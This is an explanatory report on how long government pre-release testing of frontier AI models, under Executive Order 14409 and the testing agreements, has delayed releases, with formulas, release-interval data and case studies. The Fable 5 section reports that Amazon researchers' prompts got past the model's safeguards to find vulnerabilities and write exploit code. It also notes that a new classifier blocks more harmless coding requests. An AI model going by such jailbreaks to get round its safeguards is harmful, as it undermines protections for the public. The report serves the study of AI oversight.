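# Does Government Pre-Release Review Delay New AI Models? Evidence from AI and from Sectors with Mandatory Premarket Testing

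## What is government pre-release review, and what counts as a delay?

In a government pre-release review, a government body tests or examines an AI model before its developer releases it. These reviews concern frontier models, the most capable of their day, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A small centre in the Commerce Department does much of the testing in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much of it in Britain. Testers look at several kinds of danger, but since the spring of 2026 the main worry has been hacking, specifically whether a model can find software flaws and combine them to break into a system.

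That worry grew sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and declined to release it to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting such flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested Mythos and found it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. A government that sees such a model early can warn hospitals and banks, or patch its own systems. But testing takes time, and rival developers release new models every few months.

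### Four forms of review, and the steps of a release

The weakest form of review is notification, in which the developer tells the government that a model is coming, perhaps includes its own test results, and carries on with the release. Early access goes further by letting government staff test the model while the developer prepares to release it. Under a fixed waiting period, the developer must wait a set number of days and may then release the model if nobody has objected. The strongest form is prior approval, in which the developer may not release the model until a regulator approves it. For other products, this is called premarket approval, and new medicines and new airliner designs in the United States both need it.

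These differ in what happens if the government doesn't respond. Under notification or early access, the developer can release the product anyway, at least formally. Under a waiting period, the developer can release it once the full period has passed. Under prior approval, the developer can't release it until the government approves it.

Where a review can cause delay also depends on how a model is released. The developer trains the model and tests it internally, and then outside testers, including government ones, test it. Some developers next give it to trusted partners, selected organisations that get access before the public does, and public release comes last. These steps overlap, and a model can stop partway. Mythos stopped at the trusted-partner stage. Anthropic gave it to a small group that included big technology companies and banks, and O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his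 own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that it added another 150 organisations on 2 June. By then the model had been at this stage for more than a month, by Anthropic's own choice.

Notification can come at any point, even during training. Early access is part of the outside-testing step and can run alongside the developer's own tests. A waiting period or an approval rule holds back release, and the government has to decide whether it applies only to the public or also to trusted partners. If it applies only to the public, trusted partners can start work on their defences in the meantime.

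### Executive Order 14409

The main American text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government computers. Section 3 deals with new models and gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model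 for "up to 30 days", and work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

A developer that follows the order to the letter gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release comes some time after that. News reports, including O'Brien's and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, generally described the 30 days as a month before public release. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage and no limit on how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered. It also has no separate rule for a developer that wants to skip the partners and release directly to the public.

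The order gives the government access for "up to" thirty days, which sets a maximum but no minimum wait. It sets no penalty if either side overruns. Under a standard clause near the end, the order gives no one an enforceable right against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review ran late.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, this is early access for a suggested length of time, not a waiting period. The White House stressed this in a social media post on the day of the signing, which O'Brien quotes: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

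The administration may not have had much choice. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier had examined the statutes a president might use to force developers into a review and thought that none provided a strong legal basis. The most likely candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. President Biden had used it in a 2023 order requiring tests of AI models, but Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier instead proposed voluntary testing two or three weeks before general release. They expected developers to agree, because the alternatives were a mandatory regime or blame for a wave of cyberattacks that testing might have prevented.

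A company may still find it hard to refuse review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary design but told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against a company it was fighting with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Londoño's concern looks reasonable given what followed. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government used export controls, a separate power, to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market temporarily that same month.

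### How 90 days became 30

Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The draft has the same access clause, except that the period is 90 days instead of 30. Both versions measure the period back from release to trusted partners, and both contain the same sentence against licensing.

The length had been in dispute for some time. Some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly went to Trump the night before the planned signing. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them and give China an edge, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Trump called off the signing, telling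 reporters, "I really thought that could've been a blocker."

The order was revived in less than two weeks. WIRED's sources credit the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI firms had also told the administration that their models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. BGR's managing director, Sean Cooksey, thought that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight, since Trump had signed practically the same document.

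Neither WIRED nor Gold and Holmes mention an estimate of how long the tests take. The 30-day period looks like a compromise between 14 and 90 days. It is decent evidence of what companies would tolerate, but weak evidence of how much time testers need.

### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete, but the administration would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to read.

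Only partial details have come out since. On 4 August officials went through the document with a group of companies that, according to Forlini, included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that at that point officials were still working out with the companies which metrics would apply and how to disclose results.

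Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text on 1 September. In the group's account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This goes further than the order's wording. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages.

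The government had to describe the records it withheld, and *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI labs, naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest was sent on 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners while the rules were still in draft. The public does not know whether the framework specifies when the 30 days begin or what happens after they end.

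### The testing agreements

An older channel, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is better documented. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and by then had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) described these five companies as every major American frontier lab. That was a slight overstatement, because Meta had still not signed in late June, when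 the White House was pressing it to do so (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

Under the agreements, the centre can test models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by the centre's parent institute, NIST, gives these details but mentions no testing period and no power to stop a release.

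It is not entirely clear how they fit with the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre plays a role in the new framework, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research. That removes one of the few public sources of information on which models it has examined and when.

### Review window, elapsed review time and added delay

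Complaints about a "30-day delay" or a "90-day delay" conflate three lengths of time that can differ widely. The review window is the period that a rule or agreement sets aside for review, such as the 30 days in the order. Elapsed review time is the calendar time from submission to decision. It includes any time in a queue and any stopped clock, meaning days that do not count toward the regulator's deadline, usually because the applicant is answering questions. Added delay is how much later the product comes out than it would have without the review.

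Suppose a developer gives a model to government testers on 1 March, under a 30-day review window. After 20 days, the testers ask for a version with weaker safeguards. The developer takes 15 days to prepare it, and the clock stops during that time. The testers then use their remaining 10 days and finish on 15 April, so the elapsed review time is 45 days. If the developer's own safety tests would have kept the model in-house until 10 April anyway, the added delay is five days. If the model had been ready for release on 1 March, the same review would have added all 45 days.

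A review window is stated in the rule that sets it. Measuring elapsed review time requires records of when a review started and ended, which drug regulators publish and AI testers mostly do not. Added delay is harder still to measure because it depends on when a product would have been released without review, and developers seldom announce their plans early enough to allow a comparison. For example, Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July 2026. That is good evidence of a review, but it doesn't show whether the model would have come out sooner without one.

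## How does a review window turn into a delay?

How long a review delays a model depends largely on how much other work the developer has left when the review starts. A 30-day review may not delay a company that submits its model a month before it could have released it, but it delays a company with a finished product by the full 30 days.

### The added-delay formula

Let R be the elapsed review time in days, counted from submission. Let F be the time the developer then needs to fix what the review finds. And let P be the preparation the developer still had to do anyway on the day it submitted the model, such as its own safety tests or lining up enough computers to serve customers. If the review and the preparation run side by side, then:

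added delay = max(0, R + F − P)

The "max" only stops the answer from falling below zero, since a quick review doesn't speed up the developer's own work.

If a hypothetical 30-day review finds nothing to fix and the developer has 30 days of preparation left, the added delay is 30 + 0 − 30, or zero. With only 10 days of preparation left, the same review adds 20 days. The same calculation applies to the earlier example of a model submitted on 1 March, where 45 days of elapsed review less 40 days of the developer's own testing leaves a delay of five days.

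Suppose the testers find a weakness that takes 15 days to repair, and P is 30 again. The formula gives 15 days of added delay, but the review may not be responsible for all of it. If the developer would have found the flaw itself before release, the repair time belongs in P and the review added no delay. If the developer would have released the model with the flaw, the review did add 15 days, but finding such flaws is its purpose. The formula also assumes that repairs start only when the review ends. If the testers report the flaw on day 10, the developer can finish the repair by day 25, before the review ends, and the repair adds no delay.

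P is the hardest of the three to estimate, and for recent models it does not look small. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes multiple weeks of attacking and hardening the system before the limited preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic put Fable 5 through internal evaluations and outside adversarial testing before its release. P also tends to be larger for more dangerous models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI slowed that model's release to add safety tests after deciding that its hacking ability could reach the top level on OpenAI's risk scale. A government review running during those extra weeks would have added less delay than the same review of a less dangerous model.

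A developer can also raise P by submitting earlier, though submitting too early limits what testers can check. They can probably measure a model's capabilities before it is finished, but they can't test safeguards that the developer hasn't built yet.

The delay is harder to see when companies plan for the review. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), tells developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that takes this advice may choose a later release date from the start and then meet it. There is then no delay relative to the announced date, even if the company would have released the model sooner without a review.

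### Two release dates, two delays

Because the order's 30 days end at the trusted-partner release, P has to run to that date, not to the public launch. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the practical delay to the open market can therefore exceed 30 days. For example, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released the model generally 13 days later, on 9 July. If a full 30-day review had come before the preview, the public would have waited 43 days from submission.

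But the partner stage counts as added delay only if the developer would otherwise have skipped it. Anthropic chose to limit its first Mythos model to partners before there was any order, and released a public version less than three months later. If the government had first examined that model for 30 days, the partners, who were using it to find and patch flaws, would have started up to a month late. The public version might not have been delayed, provided that Anthropic could build its safeguards in the meantime and didn't need the partners' experience to do it. A review can therefore delay defenders more than it delays ordinary customers, even though the policy is about cyber defence.

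### Queues

R includes any time a model spends waiting for an available tester. This wait can grow very quickly well before the testers are fully booked.

The simplest standard model of a queue has one testing team that takes models in order of arrival. Models arrive at random, and the length of a test varies a lot from one model to the next. Over the long run, the average time from arrival to finished test is:

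mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity means the number of models the team could test per month if it always had one to work on. Suppose a team can test two models a month, so that a test takes half a month on average. If one model arrives per month, the mean time for waiting and testing is 1/(2 − 1), or one month, half of it spent waiting. If 1.8 models arrive per month, the mean time is 1/(2 − 1.8), or five months, of which four and a half are spent waiting.

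The team in the second case is busy 90% of the time, which leaves too little slack to catch up after a busy spell. At 1.9 arrivals a month the average rises to ten months, and at two or more the queue keeps growing. Raising capacity from 2 to 2.5 models a month, with 1.8 still arriving, cuts the average from five months to about six weeks. Extra testers can therefore save far more time than a shorter official window would.

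Real reviews won't match these figures exactly. If every test took half a month, the five-month average would fall to 2.75 months, because much of the waiting comes from the occasional very long test. A queue also takes time to build, so a few busy months would not produce the full five-month average. However, waits get longer when models arrive in bunches, and AI models do. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Regulators of other products have built up backlogs.

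When there is a queue, the delay also depends on when the 30 days begin. If they begin at submission, the testing team has to either let some models through before testing is finished or miss the deadline. If they begin when a tester opens the file, the team can meet its 30-day limit every time while developers wait for months.

### A later release or a slower rate of release

A delay of known length can still affect the pace of AI in either of two ways. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 90 days and now faces an added 30-day delay on each one.

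In the first case, the developer starts on the next model while the government reviews the current one. Every model comes out 30 days late, but releases are still 90 days apart, so the public still gets about four models a year.

In the second case, each model must clear review before work on the next begins. This lengthens the release cycle from 90 days to 120, so the developer releases about three models a year instead of four, a quarter fewer. The delays also add up, so the first model is 30 days late, the second 60 and the fourth 120.

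Which case applies depends on what the developer may do with an unreleased model. If its staff can use the model during the review to write code, run experiments or produce training data, work on the successor continues and the first case applies. This is true under Executive Order 14409, whose 30 days concern release to outsiders. Internal use matters more as models do more of the work of building other models. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was its first model whose training other models had significantly helped to supervise. A rule that also barred internal use would move a developer toward the second case. So would the 60-to-90-day wait that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026, because a much stronger model couldn't help build the next one until the wait ended.

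Most developers would probably fall between the two, though much nearer the first. Engineers who are answering the government's questions are not working on the next model. If that added five days to each cycle, the 90 days would become 95 and output would drop by about 5%. Developers also learn some things only from public use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that it knew would catch some harmless requests, and Axios reports that the company expected to loosen them as testing continued after launch. A later launch delays that learning and the revenue that pays for the next training run.

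### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

The companies' release logs show how review windows of 30, 60 and 90 days compare with the pace of model releases. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Google's developer log (2026), and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). For Anthropic and OpenAI, a release counts if the model was the company's new public flagship. For Google, the first public version of each top-tier Gemini model counts, even if it was a preview.

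| Company and period | Days between successive releases | Gaps under 30 days | Gaps under 60 days | Gaps under 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Aug 2025 to Nov 2026 | 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenAI, Mar to Sep 2026 | 50, 76, 56 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Google, Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | 48, 238, 93 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Google, Oct to Nov 2026 | 28 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

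Anthropic's run of releases goes from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2, which reached Google's cloud service on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's goes from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, and its dates mark when outside developers could first build on each model. Google has two rows because Gemini 3.5 Pro came out at some point between February and October 2026, which splits those eight months into two gaps.

The median of the 15 gaps is 56 days. A 30-day delay is shorter than 13 of them, so a company's model would nearly always come out before its successor was due. A 60-day delay is longer than 8 of the gaps, and a 90-day delay is longer than 13. The executive order's cut from 90 days to 30 therefore made a larger practical difference than you would expect from the number of days alone.

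A delay longer than the gap between releases doesn't by itself reduce the number of models, but it does leave a company with more than one model waiting at once. Anthropic released a flagship every 58 days on average, so a 90-day review of each would keep an average of about 1.6 of its models under review, compared with about 0.5 for a 30-day review. The gap between releases can also be shorter than the time it takes to build a model. Fable 5 followed Opus 4.8 by 12 days, which is too short to train a frontier model, so Anthropic must have worked on the two at once. This is further reason to think that the first case above, in which models come out later but at the same rate, is closer to the truth.

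A delay can still use up most of a model's useful life. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's log, Google will send all requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December. Argon will then have been in service for 63 days. If a review had delayed Argon by 30 days but not Carbon, Argon would have come out on 12 November, two days after Carbon.

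From 5 February to 10 November 2026 the three companies released at least 13 of these models, or about 1.4 a month. As a rough estimate, an office with the hypothetical capacity of two a month would take an average of 1/(2 − 1.4) months per model, including time in the queue. That is about 50 days, well over a 30-day window. The true number of submissions could be lower, since some of these models may fall below the classified threshold for hacking ability, or higher, since other companies also build frontier models.

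### Minor updates and repeat submissions

The number of submissions depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Between 3 September and 5 November 2026, OpenAI's log lists one new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, five other general or specialised models in the GPT-6 family, a further version, GPT-6.1 Sol, a refreshed version of the model behind ChatGPT, and a fix to how two of the models handled images. If each needed its own review, OpenAI alone would have made nine submissions in nine weeks, or more than four a month, and the illustrative office that can review two a month would never catch up.

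The image repair came on 25 September, three days after OpenAI released the two models. Under a rule that treated every change as a new model, customers would have had the fault for another month, and a security fix would have been delayed just as long. Frequent releases raise a similar problem. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, new versions on 6 May and 5 June, and a stable version on 17 June. Consecutive 30-day reviews of these four versions would have taken 120 days, but Google released them all within 84.

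Exempting everything that a company calls an update would miss some of the riskiest releases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a variant of an existing family, built to investigate and reproduce software flaws. Google offers approved customers versions of Gemini 4 for defensive security work, and the identifiers of these versions include the word "permissive". A review of hacking ability ought to catch changes like these. A trigger based on measured ability, or on whether the developer has loosened the model's safeguards, would identify them better than one based on the model's name.

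Repeat submissions can add to the delay. Suppose a 30-day review finds a flaw, the developer spends 15 days fixing it, and the testers then take another 30 days to test the repaired model. If 30 days of preparation overlap with the first review, the added delay is 30 + 15 + 30 − 30, or 45 days. If the testers check only the repair and take five days, the added delay is 20 days.

Returning models also take up places in the queue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1.2 new models arrive each month at the office that can test two a month. The average time per submission is 1/(2 − 1.2), or 1.25 months. If half of those models come back once, the office receives 1.8 submissions a month and the average rises to about five months, even for developers whose models pass the first time.

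## How long has government review held up AI models so far?

Before the summer of 2026, government testing probably delayed AI models by a few days at most. In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, and the public waited another 13 days for it. Only the GPT-5.6 delay came from pre-release review, because Fable 5 was already on sale. OpenAI then chose to delay its next flagship model by several weeks.

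### Outside testers' access before release

Developers seldom say when a government body received a model. Most available dates are in testers' reports and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates that give a length of time. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is second-hand, but nearly every entry quotes its source.

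| Model and release date | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | Access from seven days before release |
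| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR and SecureBio are nonprofits. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Their tests show how much time companies have been willing to give outsiders, though they are not government reviews. The government testers on the list never got much more than a week. The list may not be typical, because many developers mention outside testing without saying how long it lasted. Google appears only once, with "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024.

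Testing time shows no steady trend. METR's rose from about a week on GPT-4.5 to three weeks on GPT-5 six months later. UK AISI's fell from eight days on Opus 4.5 to three working days on Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later.

Some of these figures overstate the time that testers had for testing. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release, but Stein and colleagues, in a paper that miclchen cites, say it had less than a week to evaluate the model. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sources can also count the same period differently. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 took 15 days and METR said three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

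### Why short access causes little delay

As long as the developer didn't put off submitting a model, a review can't delay it by more than the time between the testers receiving it and its release. For two of the government tests, that limit is seven days for Sonnet 4.5 and 11 days for Opus 4.5, which UK AISI began testing on 13 November. The limit for METR's work on GPT-5 is 28 days.

The true delays were probably close to zero. The delay for Opus 4.5 would have reached the 11-day ceiling only if Anthropic had a finished model on 13 November and nothing left to do but wait for UK AISI. Much more likely, the company had a launch date in mind and offered the testers some of the time that remained. In that case, the elapsed review time R falls within the developer's own preparation time P, and the added delay is zero unless the testers find a problem that takes a long time to fix.

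Under this arrangement, testing is cut short instead of delaying the release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one.

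A simple calculation gives a feel for what a few days can matter. Suppose that a model has one serious flaw, that a team would need ten days on average to find it, and that the team is equally likely to succeed on any given day. The chance of finding it within t days is:

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance of finding the flaw is then 26% after three days, 55% after eight and 86% after 20, the number of business days that Europe's code of practice treats as appropriate for most such tests. The ten-day average is invented, but for any flaw that takes much longer than a week to find on average, shortening the test from eight days to three cuts the chance of finding it by more than half.

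Calendar days are a poor measure of effort, though. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. Three thousand hours would take one person about 75 working weeks, but 25 people could do it in three weeks. More staff and automated tests can make up for a short review period when the work is easy to divide, such as trying many different attacks. They help less when testers need one result before they can design the next experiment, which was roughly Apollo's problem.

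Another weakness of early access is that a test that finds no problems doesn't always apply to the version the public gets, because developers may keep training a model or change its safeguards after testers receive it. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

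At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive under export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive American technology. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

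According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 19 days. The first Mythos 5 users, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies, waited 14 days. Other Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad, waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating their access when the controls ended.

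The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It tried the same tasks on weaker models, and several found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was already widely available.

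The government's public explanation was more general. According to Bove, officials feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models by using unusual prompts to get around their safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter didn't specify the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. It also warned that requiring the whole industry to recall models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably an exaggeration if a developer can fix each jailbreak in a couple of weeks, but Anthropic has a point that no current model can resist all of them.

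Anthropic and the government spent part of the time reviewing Amazon's evidence. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

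The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't give a rate, but it had already set Fable 5's launch filters to block more harmless requests than those of any earlier Anthropic model. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the fix added little security and gave programmers more refusals. If the government knew of a more serious version of the technique, the fix may have been worth the extra refusals. Neither side has published enough to show which is the case.

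The two sides also describe the ending differently. Anthropic writes that it worked closely with the government and that the resolution was constructive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). "Approve" was accurate, because Anthropic couldn't legally restore foreign users' access until the government lifted the controls. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

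Fable 5 is the case with the clearest cause so far. The model was on sale on 12 June, so nobody has to estimate when it would have come out without the government. But its 19 days were a withdrawal and don't belong in an average of review delays. The government had tested the model before release, and that didn't prevent the recall three days after it.

The suspension gives a rough idea of how long a repair can take. The controls ended 18 days after the directive, a period that covered the argument over the evidence, the new classifier and the government's tests of it. In the formula, those 18 days are F plus a second round of review. A developer that got the same finding from a pre-release review might need less time, since it would not also be negotiating over a recall. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its safeguards and models, with its own technical staff working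 alongside the testers. That should reveal some of these problems before launch, when fixing them is less disruptive.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on the same day the government let some users back onto Mythos 5. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected limits this tight. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

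OpenAI had already been previewing the model to officials for about a month, including at meetings Altman held at the White House in early June. OpenAI wrote only that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities, so it is unclear how much of this was hands-on testing.

CAISI did more testing during the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the government had approved the public release, and OpenAI released the model that Thursday. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. He didn't list the changes there, so it is hard to know whether they fixed serious weaknesses.

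OpenAI also used the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, and it planned to use customers' feedback to reduce needless blocks and delays before the wider release. Outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards during this time. Some of this work would have been worth doing without a government request, though OpenAI could have done much of it after a public launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

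Accounts differ on whether the government was holding the model back. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. A White House official rejected the term "green light", telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

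The official was right about the law, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory preclearance, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request. The government had forced its main rival's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and they were still unavailable to the public when the preview began. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected more trouble if it refused. The request probably caused a delay even though it wasn't legally binding.

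The length of the delay depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done. If it would have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the government delayed the full release by 13 days. The model seems to have been nearly ready by then. The chief executive of MagicPath AI, an outside tester, wrote on launch day that he had been using it for months, and OpenAI had already spent weeks hardening it against attack. The company also said at the time that a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release models.

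OpenAI also said it phased the release because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model this capable. It might have chosen a short partner stage even without government review, in which case the added delay would be less than 13 days. The delay could exceed 13 days only if the earlier talks had already pushed back the preview. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the government's cybersecurity concerns postponed the rollout, but that fits a later public release just as well as a later preview.

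The order's review window was up to 30 days, although the framework for applying it did not exist yet. The elapsed review time was about six weeks, from the first previews in late May to the reported green light on 7 July. The added delay was probably somewhat under two weeks, because most of those six weeks overlapped with OpenAI's own preparation.

There is no sign that the 13-day delay held up the next model. GPT-5.6 came out 76 days after OpenAI's previous flagship, and the next flagship followed 56 days later. If GPT-5.6 had reached the public on 26 June, the gaps would have been 63 and 69 days. The shorter second gap is what one would expect if OpenAI kept working on the next model during the review, but two gaps are too few to prove that it did.

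### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model OpenAI rated "critical", the top level for hacking ability on its risk scale. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of that level. Yet there was no public stand-off with the government over Astra, and OpenAI itself seems to have chosen to wait before releasing it.

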